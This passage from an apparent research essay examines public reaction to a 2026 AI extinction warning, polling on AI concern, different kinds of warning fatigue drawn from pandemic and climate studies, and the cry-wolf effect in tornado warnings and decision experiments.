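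When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, more were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%).

### Where AI ranked among voters' priorities

Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November, eight weeks after the resignation. If Coxon's warning had led people to rank AI as a more important problem, polls in October should have shown it.

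AI mattered to many people but ranked well below the economy. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered most to their vote. The economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war in Iran (64%) all ranked above AI (35%). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found the economy, health care and the war at the top. In another AP-NORC survey, reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about 8 in 10 registered voters said the next Congress should concentrate on the cost of living, and about 7 in 10 said it should concentrate on ending the war.

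Even 35% exaggerates how high AI ranked. People could name as many issues as they liked, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. They may also have had jobs or electricity bills in mind when they chose AI. Gallup uses a stricter test, an open question that asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In its *Most Important Problem* series, the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in both August and September 2026.

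| What people said | Share | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Think AI is developing too fast | 64% | September | Labow |
| Count AI among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | October | EconoTimes |
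| Name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 1% | September | Gallup |

The Gallup figure also has weaknesses. Because of rounding, the share could have doubled from 0.6% to 1.2% without any visible change. A woman who fears that AI will take her job might answer "unemployment" rather than name AI. Gallup dates its September survey to the first of the month, a week before Coxon resigned, so the figure may reflect concern about AI before the warning more than after it.

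An issue's rank among public priorities also depends on what else is happening. In the autumn of 2026, Americans were living through a war and high prices. The same warning in a quieter year might have moved AI further up the list.

When voters give an issue low priority, politicians can ignore what they say they want. A senator whose voters overwhelmingly favour safety standards can still oppose those standards with little risk of losing their support, if nearly all of them will vote based on the price of groceries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbying and institutions mostly determine the outcome. A voter who did put AI first would also have had trouble knowing which party to support. Labow reported that in September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and neither party was a clear favourite among the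 rest.

### Did the warning make people act?

In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public. They predicted that a stark message would catch people's attention but that most would then dismiss it, because people don't like to dwell on their own death. They admitted that they had no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI.

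Some of this now looks too pessimistic. The Coxon episode shows that an extinction warning from a junior employee can draw enormous attention and get prominent politicians in both parties to speak up within two days. Nearly three-quarters of adults in the September polls were concerned about human survival, which doesn't look like dismissal. But the point about priority has held up well. The warning seems to have mobilised politicians, at least to make statements, before there was any sign that it had mobilised voters.

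It is still unknown whether ordinary people did anything because of Coxon, and opinion polls can't settle the question. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested tracking campaign groups' membership and the donations they receive. Letters to Congress could be another measure. Even a jump in these after 8 September would be hard to attribute to him, because so much else was in the news.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who talked to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told Ortutay and Sanders. Although one remark proves little, his illustrates how low efficacy can be an obstacle to action.

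People have acted against data centers. In the first three months of 2026, before Coxon joined Anthropic, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to figures Lichtenberg quotes from the monitoring group Data Center Watch. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 72% of adults in the Quinnipiac survey opposed an AI data center in their own community, EconoTimes reported.

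Acting against a planned data center is easier than acting against extinction risk because the data center has a specific location, its opponents live near each other, and they can see whether they have won. But these opponents may not be reliable allies for campaigners against extinction risk, since someone who objects to a higher electricity bill could be content with the same building two counties away.

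### *The Day After*

The television film *The Day After* may be the closest precedent for a warning that reaches a whole country at once. It depicts a nuclear war and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it when it aired on American television in November 1983.

Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* among films that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public. This is awkward for their argument, because the film confronted viewers with mass death, which they say people avoid. They answer that memories of bombed cities made nuclear war feel close. They may be right, but the form of the warning could also matter. Viewers of the film spent about two hours with characters who had names and families, whereas most people who came across Coxon's post probably gave it a few seconds.

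The size of the audience doesn't show that the film worked, any more than 142 million views show that Coxon did. Surveys of viewers before and after the broadcast are better evidence, but they have some of the same weaknesses as the Harvard study. People chose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more interested in nuclear war. Comparing viewers with non-viewers afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who skipped the film could still read about it or hear colleagues discuss it the next morning. If the film influenced them too, the comparison would understate its effect.

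The film also had less room to change opinion than its horrors might suggest. By 1983 the United States already had a large movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and few viewers probably needed a film to learn that nuclear war would be terrible. A viewer could be badly shaken and still give a pollster the same answers as the week before. Someone whose opinions hadn't changed might also have joined a local freeze group because the neighbours were talking about it for the first time.

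## The different things called warning fatigue

*The Day After* was a single broadcast, but most people have heard warnings about climate change, Covid-19 or AI many times. Officials and campaigners often fear that people will tire of repeated warnings. They may use "fatigue" to mean any of four reactions, which have different causes and need different remedies.

| Reaction | What happens | What it predicts | What would relieve it |
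|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People stop noticing a signal that keeps repeating | Each repetition gets a weaker response, even when acting on it costs nothing | Fewer warnings, or one that is noticeably different |
| Exhaustion | Following costly advice wears people out | People drop costly precautions but keep cheap ones | Cheaper precautions, practical help, periods of rest |
| Displacement | Another threat takes over | Interest falls when a new crisis arrives and recovers when it passes | The end of the other crisis |
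| Avoidance | The news upsets people, so they turn away from it | The most worried people follow the news least | Less frequent news, and a remedy they believe in |

Habituation comes closest to warning fatigue in the strict sense. Distrust after false alarms is a loss of credibility, and it can occur in people who are not tired. Mackie discusses both this distrust and desensitisation in *False Alarms and Near Misses*.

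### Switching off from the briefings

Many doctors use software that flags possible problems with a patient's treatment. If it flags too many trivial problems, they start to ignore the alerts, including important ones. Williams and Dienes (2021) argued in *The public aren't complacent, they're confused* that this "alert fatigue" had spread to the British public during the pandemic. People in their research found the government's press conferences, which were daily at one point, confusing or excessive, and some deliberately stopped following them.

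Much of what they describe is confusion more than boredom. At one time people in Britain could exercise outdoors once a day, alone. Later they could exercise as often as they liked and in groups, then only once a day again, but with one other person. Some people ended up following a mixture of rules from different months, and breaking a rule they didn't know about isn't a sign of fatigue.

Williams and Dienes recommended fewer announcements, and larger but less frequent changes to the rules. This might reduce both boredom and confusion, so its success wouldn't show which had been the problem. Their research also can't show how many people stopped paying attention, or whether those people would have listened to the next announcement if they had heard fewer before it.

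### Distancing and masks

During the pandemic, "fatigue" usually meant exhaustion. The World Health Organization's *Pandemic fatigue* (2020) proposed ways to keep the public willing to take precautions, such as letting people live their lives at lower risk instead of imposing broad restrictions that some could not keep up.

Petherick and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this exhaustion in 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and in mobile-phone data on people's movements in 124 countries. They adjusted for how strict the rules were at the time, to avoid concluding that people had grown careless when they were going out more because the rules had loosened.

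People's reported avoidance of gatherings fell by 0.68 points on a five-point scale in the five to six months after their country's first restrictions, and their avoidance of going out fell by 0.54. Both recovered slightly in the autumn of 2020. Mask-wearing rose throughout and was almost one point higher after seven to eight months than at the start.

Distancing may have declined while mask-wearing did not because distancing was harder to keep up. A mask is a small nuisance that people get used to, whereas the twentieth weekend without friends may be harder than the first. This explanation fits better than the idea that people stopped listening to health officials, because the same officials recommended both behaviours. But masks also became easier to buy and more normal to wear during the same months. Petherick and colleagues treated fatigue as only one of several possible causes of the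 decline in distancing. Others include money worries, weaker enforcement and a changing sense of the risk.

Italian data also point to the burden of complying with restrictions. Italy placed its regions in tiers of restrictions, and people's movements increased faster under the strictest tier. According to Medical Xpress (2022), every two weeks in that tier added about 3% to relative mobility beyond the average trend. The data came only from Facebook and Google users who had agreed to share their location.

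Petherick and colleagues found that distancing also declined less in countries where people trusted each other, but that trust in institutions mattered little. Staying at home achieves more if others do the same, so people may give up when they suspect that their neighbours already have.

### Was the public tired at all?

In *Pandemic fatigue?* (2021), the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury objected to the whole idea of pandemic fatigue. They pointed out that about 90% or more of people in Britain were still following the main precautions most of the time. When a new lockdown began in January 2021, 85% supported it and 77% thought it should have started sooner.

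Self-isolation was the major exception. Only about 18% of those who were infected, or had been in contact with an infected person, stayed at home as instructed. Reicher and Drury blamed a lack of money, space and help with shopping. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, but just as motivated. In New York, which offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, adherence was as high as 95%.

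They thought that talk of fatigue did harm. It had given the British government a reason to delay restrictions in March 2020 and again that October. It also made rising infections look like the fault of a weak-willed public, when people lacked the support they needed. The public overestimated how many others were breaking the rules because house parties were more likely to make the news than quiet evenings at home, and people who think others have given up have less reason to keep following the rules themselves.

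The article was an opinion piece, and both authors sat on groups advising the government, but its point about self-isolation is a good one. The 18% figure is a single level, and only a decline over time could be evidence of exhaustion.

But their 90% doesn't rule out the decline that Petherick and colleagues found. On the five-point scale, average distancing fell from about 4.2 to about 3.6. A man who saw nobody in April and one friend a week by September has relaxed, but can still truthfully report that he follows the rules most of the time. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a study of 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022, also found that adherence was mostly stable. Support for the measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic, which doesn't look like steadily growing fatigue.

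### From tiredness to anger

A drop in distancing is only indirect evidence of exhaustion, since people may also go out more because they are less afraid. For *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) asked people directly. Between September 2020 and July 2021, they asked 49,116 people in eight Western countries whether they could keep up with the restrictions for much longer.

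Fatigue rose by about 6 points every six months on a scale from 0 to 100, after adjusting for deaths and the strictness of the rules. This is slow, given that the British government had feared exhaustion within weeks. Fatigue was also higher when the rules were stricter and lower when more people were dying. People who could see the need for restrictions seem to have tired of them less.

The most fatigued people scored about 40 points higher than the least fatigued on opposition to the restrictions, 29 points higher on belief in Covid conspiracies and 14 points higher on distrust of the government. But some of them may have distrusted the government long before the pandemic. So Jørgensen and colleagues also compared each person's answers over time for those who had answered more than once, about half of them Danish. Someone who went from the lowest level of fatigue to the highest became about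 12 points more opposed to restrictions, 3 points more inclined to believe the conspiracies and 4 points more distrustful.

These smaller figures are better estimates of fatigue's effect. Even they could be too high, because losing a job between two surveys, for example, could make someone both more tired and angrier. Still, they suggest that a warning can backfire regardless of how often people hear it, because some people will turn against whoever gave the advice if following it is burdensome for long enough.

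Michael Bang Petersen, who led the project, said in Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* that governments should tighten and loosen restrictions as needed, and explain why. This is in tension with the advice from Williams and Dienes, because loosening the rules gives exhausted people a rest but also produces the frequent changes that confused the British public. If a government doesn't know which kind of fatigue it faces, it could make one worse by treating the other.

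### The finite pool of worry

People who have stopped thinking about a danger may have found something else to worry about. The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about a new threat displaces worry about older ones. Elke Weber applied it to environmental concern in the 1990s. It seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when concern about climate change dropped and more people doubted that the problem was real or serious.

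Covid-19 provided a much stronger test, since it gave almost everyone a new worry within weeks. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. This was evidence against a hypothesis that Weber, who co-wrote the paper, had promoted.

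Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), found much the same in Britain, where they surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three showed no significant change. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Three months into a strict lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid-19. Meanwhile the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

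Studies that rely on tweets alone support the hypothesis more. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reported fewer tweets about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, but this could just as well reflect a shift in attention rather than less worry. A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), comes closer to measuring worry. It found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets during Covid-19 surges, an effect that was strongest in 2020 and then weakened. But what people choose to post is a poor substitute for asking them how they feel, and those who post about climate change are a small and unusual group.

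So displacement probably acts on salience more than on concern.

These surveys also found that decades of climate warnings had not worn away public concern in Britain by 2020. Concern had dipped after 2008, but it held up through the pandemic, and people were slightly more convinced than a year earlier that climate change was real. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. That stability may also be bad news for campaigners, because people who had heard about the school strikes, the Australian wildfires or the melting glaciers were no more likely than others to have become more concerned. Since those events fell between the two surveys, they may have hidden a small loss of concern that Covid-19 would otherwise have caused.

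### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an American policy scholar, offered an explanation for fading interest that doesn't require a rival crisis. His article "Up and Down with Ecology" divided public attention to a problem into five stages. At first only experts and campaigners care. Then a crisis alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Next they realise what they would have to give up to solve it, and then their interest gradually declines. In the last stage the problem enters what Downs, quoted by Cahn, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

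People can be put off slowing AI down by sacrifices they have not yet made, whereas in a pandemic they tire of sacrifices they are already making. For example, a voter might become less supportive on learning that slowing AI down could also slow medical research.

The cycle is hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can call any fall in interest the decline and any later rise a recurrence. Even if attention fades, a short burst of it may be enough to get something done. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's account, found that organisational activity on an issue peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. By this measure, a warning could succeed even if nobody was talking about it two years later, provided that a law or an agency was in place by then.

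### Too upset to look

People who avoid news about a danger may be terrified of it, unlike habituated people, who are calm. A man from Argentina interviewed for *Migrant Men Living in Brazil during the Pandemic* stopped looking at the news because he "would cry and panic". Both the disease and the government's handling of the pandemic upset him. In Slovenia, a survey of 1,000 people found that media debates about Covid-19 had exhausted young people in particular, according to The Slovenia Times' *Survey indicates signs of pandemic fatigue showing in Slovenia*.

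This evidence is thin, and other findings complicate it. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a study by Ford and colleagues in which people with more pandemic fatigue wanted to avoid information about Covid-19 but kept looking for it. They also cite studies in which more fatigued people were more afraid of the virus, whereas habituation would predict less fear.

Researchers have sometimes measured exhaustion and avoidance together. In *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, pandemic fatigue includes weariness with both taking precautions and keeping informed. An experiment with 1,584 people showed that this kind of demotivation lowers the intention to take precautions. But these are different problems, because a person can find the news unbearable and still wear a mask, or follow the news closely and start going to parties.

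Avoidance resembles what Witte's model predicts for frightened people who see no remedy. If the model applies here, telling people what they can do should help more than giving them less information.

### Four kinds of fatigue with AI

Exhaustion is the easiest of the four to rule out for AI, at least among the general public. Ordinary people have had to do almost nothing in response to warnings about AI, so they have no burdensome precautions to be tired of. That would change if governments restricted AI tools that people had come to depend on. Experience from the pandemic suggests that people would then accept the restrictions longest where they could see the need for them, which is harder when the catastrophe hasn't happened and there are no deaths to count.

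Habituation is plausible, because the claim that AI could kill everyone has changed little since 2023. Yet Jacob Coxon's version of it in September 2026 drew far more attention than the earlier resignations had. If repetition alone determined the response, his would have drawn less. But one case isn't enough to rule habituation out, and a resignation backed by colleagues may have been different enough to reach people who had stopped noticing signed statements.

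Displacement fits the autumn of 2026, when voters ranked war and high prices far above AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. This looks like fatigue only if AI used to rank higher, and there is little sign that it did.

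These polls could hardly detect people who avoid reading about AI because it frightens them. To find them, researchers would have to ask about both fear and news habits, then check whether the most fearful people read the least.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Polls that repeat the same question are a more direct way to look for fatigue, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. One of the better series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned.

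| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous and the best-known warnings began. The total has hardly changed since. Someone who saw only the figures for all adults might conclude that three more years of warnings had no effect, either because people were tired of them or because everyone who could be worried already was.

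A ceiling of about 50% on concern is hard to reconcile with the figures by age. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, to 55%, and among the oldest adults it had already reached 61% in 2023. But the question can miss rising concern, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened gives the same answer both times. About half of the country already gives that answer, so the question can't measure any further increase in their concern.

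General fatigue doesn't fit the young any better, since their concern kept rising. It best fits people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Some of them had moved into an older group by then, but by a rough calculation that explains only about 2 of the 12 points. Most of the change was towards feeling equally concerned and excited, and the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%. They may have tired of warnings, or they may have got used to AI, perhaps by using it at work. The over-65s, who presumably heard many of the same warnings, changed very little.

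Worry about jobs also kept growing. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in under a year on a similar question. People who had stopped responding to bad news about AI would not have answered like this, although respondents may have been reacting more to what they saw at work than to warnings.

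Pew's question is about daily life, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction. YouGov has asked people directly how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In its spring 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that this share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

The ten-point fall is the best evidence of fatigue in any of these polls, and it is too large to be chance. But the 2023 poll took place soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the extinction question came after two others, which may have influenced the answers. Concern may have risen briefly and then returned to its usual level.

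The later rise is also hard to explain by fatigue, because the warnings had not stopped. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the change from 37% to 43% could be mostly sampling error. But over the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose in every YouGov poll, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

None of these surveys included a question about how many warnings people had heard, so they can't separate fatigue from other causes. The national figures also don't show whether the parties' views diverged.

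## False alarms and trust in the next warning

People may also stop responding to warnings because earlier ones didn't come true. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. Unlike fatigue, it depends on whether earlier warnings came true, and two false alarms may be enough to cause it.

The boy who cried wolf lied, but people who issue warnings honestly and skillfully will also raise many false alarms if a precaution is a small burden and the harm it prevents is large.

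### When a small chance is worth acting on

Suppose that a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a precaution costing *C* would prevent it. People who take the precaution pay *C* whatever happens. People who don't will lose *L* some of the time and nothing the rest of the time, which averages out at *p* × *L*. The precaution is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

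*p* > *C*/*L*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this cost-loss rule to the fable. If six villagers each leave an hour's work worth $10, the alarm costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The ratio of cost to loss, *C*/*L*, is then 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

If the chance of a wolf is only just above 10% each time the boy shouts, about nine in ten of his warnings will be false alarms, even though he was right to give every one. The chance that his first three warnings will all be false alarms is about 73%, and the villagers in the fable lost patience after two or three. In practice he would sometimes have stronger evidence, such as fresh tracks, so his share of false alarms would be lower.

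False alarms also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion, although many of them carried on as normal. In 2007 the National Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and started warning only the area near the storm, which it expected to be 70% to 75% smaller. Smaller warning areas reduce the time people spend on precautions without making forecasters wait for stronger evidence.

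### A low bar for catastrophes

The larger a possible loss, the less likely it needs to be to justify a precaution. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people often forget this principle when they discuss AI. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering". Price argues that anyone who wants to set aside a risk of extinction needs to be extremely sure, and so carries a heavier burden of proof than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

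Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. He suggests that the risk limit for a technology that might threaten the whole species should be closer to commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

One objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, since a person can always claim that an enormous disaster is barely possible. Price agrees that this is a problem in general, and would rely on experts to filter out baseless claims. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny.

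His principle also leaves open what people should do once they take a risk seriously. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and either a research programme costing 1 unit or a halt costing 200 would prevent it. The research is worth paying for if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, but the halt only if it is above 20%. A person who thinks the chance is 5% should therefore take the risk seriously and still oppose the halt.

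A more practical objection is that public warnings use up trust. If forecasters warn of every small chance of danger, people may stop responding before a real danger arrives. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that fewer people obey when more warnings turn out to be false alarms. In the simplest version, the share who obey equals the threshold for warning, so 10% of people obey if forecasters warn whenever the chance is above 10%, and 60% obey if they wait until it is above 60%. The best threshold is then about 58% when the precaution costs almost nothing compared with the loss. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

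A threshold of 58% would mean giving no warning of a 50% risk of extinction. But the 58% figure depends on how quickly people lose patience with false alarms, which Roulston and Smith assumed rather than measured. With a more tolerant public and a *C*/*L* of 1%, the best threshold in their model fell to about 30%. When people were very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%, because there were hardly any warnings that people would obey.

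### What three false alarms do to trust

A listener who loses trust after false alarms can be rational. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that a warner is reliable, meaning that his warnings come true as often as he implies, and a 30% chance that he is an alarmist, whose warnings come true only 5% of the time. She hears three warnings, and nothing happens after any of them.

If he implied each time that the harm was as likely as not, a reliable warner would have had a 12.5% chance of three misses in a row (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). An alarmist would have had an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each of these by how likely she thought that kind of warner was to begin with:

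(0.7 × 0.125) / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.857) ≈ 0.25.

Her trust has fallen from 70% to about 25%. If he had instead put the chance at 10% each time, three misses would be about what she should expect even from a reliable warner, and her trust would hardly change.

| Warnings with no event | Trust if he implied a 50% chance | Trust if he stated a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
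| 2 | 39% | 68% |
| 3 | 25% | 66% |

About 36 uneventful warnings at 10% would damage trust as much as three at 50%. The damage depends on the probability the listener hears. If the warner means 10% but says only that people should be very worried, and she takes this to mean 50%, uneventful warnings lose him most of her trust even though he judged the risk correctly.

Less trust doesn't always justify ignoring the next warning. In the 50% case, the listener initially gives a warning a 36.5% chance of coming true, because the warner might be an alarmist. After three false alarms, she lowers that to about 16%. This is still above the 10% at which the villagers should get out of bed, so by the cost-loss rule they gave up on the boy too early. If the precaution cost a fifth of the loss, the threshold would be 20%, and she would be right to stop responding.

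*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online forum post, retells the fable with a boy who states his odds. The villagers hear only "wolf", call him an alarmist, and are eaten on the third day. The moral is that many false alarms are weak evidence against an unlikely catastrophe, and the arithmetic supports this. But low stated odds also make it hard for a listener to judge the warner. If a reliable warner said 5%, his warnings would come true exactly as often as the alarmist's, so her trust would stay at 70% no matter how many false alarms she heard.

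The example assumes that the warning didn't prevent the harm, which is disputed for Y2K and swine flu. It also assumes that people keep track of how warnings turn out, and tornado warnings provide a way to check this.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service records how each warning turned out, so researchers can compare places that have had many false alarms with places that have had fewer.

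Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more, other things being equal. Their results also suggested that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Forecasters have since set a higher threshold for issuing warnings and are now more likely to miss a tornado, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

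Casualty figures can't show whether people died because they distrusted the warning. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to look for links between the warning system's accuracy, people's trust and their intended response. People's impressions of the system's accuracy partly reflected its real record. Those who thought it was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say that they would take cover in a hypothetical storm. These results fit the cry-wolf effect, although people may act differently in a real storm.

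For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 severe weather events, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had actually done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimated odds of acting were about 18% lower when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet these people didn't seem to know their county's record. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale up to 10, although the ratio in most of the counties was above 50%. Their impression of the ratio also didn't predict whether they had acted.

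Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states and did not find that false tornado alarms made people less likely to act. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, while the actual figure for their counties averaged nearly 90%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual figures. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken action in a past tornado. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted.

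### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the last two results. Given the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys, a ratio ten points higher could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 6%, much less than the 18% in the earlier study.

A better explanation is that Trainor and colleagues compared only 17 counties. They interviewed 804 people, but everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio. If people in a few of the counties with high ratios were less inclined to take shelter for some other reason, such as a weaker storm, false alarms would appear to be the cause. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and the researchers themselves urged caution. But Lim and colleagues' surveys have problems too. People had to remember what they did in a storm that might have been years earlier, and about 30%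 lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study.

The casualty figures are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on anyone's memory, but they also compare places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, point out that where people live is related both to forecast accuracy and to their income, background risk and willingness to take chances. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for several features of the storms and the warnings, but any such adjustment may miss a relevant difference.

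People also don't count false alarms the way forecasters do. Officially, a warning is a false alarm if the tornado touches down outside the warned area, but a family that sees a wrecked barn on the news may think the forecaster did well. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. Only the second kind gives people much reason for distrust. *False Alarms and Near Misses* recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit scepticism, but according to Trainor and colleagues, there was no official way to tell people that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why.

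Relief may also protect trust. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people felt much more relieved and grateful, and no angrier, after learning a warning was false than they had during the warning. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. People may overstate how sensibly they would react, but these answers don't suggest that the public feels cheated.

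### Experiments with false alarms and stated odds

Experimenters can avoid the problem of comparing places by randomly choosing who gets false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, it therefore paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

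Even at the level of caution the researchers treated as ideal, 64% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. When they added nine more, raising the share to 68%, the students trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and lost more money. The effect was moderate. Lowering the share of false alarms slightly below the ideal made no significant difference, and lowering it a lot led to worse decisions, presumably because the advice then missed freezing nights. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

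Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found much the same in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, so it made sense to pay only when the loss was more than 75% likely. When it was, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation to pay. False alarms made both groups less likely to respond to the next alarm, but the effect was larger for players who saw only the recommendation. As in the Bayesian example, a warning that sounds certain loses more credibility when it fails. A follow-up experiment explained to players how the recommendation was worked out, but this did not make up for leaving out the probability.

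In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' online experiment, members of the British public went through nine imaginary growing seasons in which they could pay to protect themselves from extreme weather. Some received forecasts that exaggerated the risk, so they had a false alarm in nearly half the seasons. These people later offered less for protection when they received a warning, but the stated probability had a much larger effect, and they still offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance.

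The experiments show that the cry-wolf effect is modest, at least when players lose a few tokens to a false alarm, and that stating the odds weakens it. They can't show how large the effect is among people who have spent a dozen nights in a cellar because of false alarms.

### A danger that can happen only once

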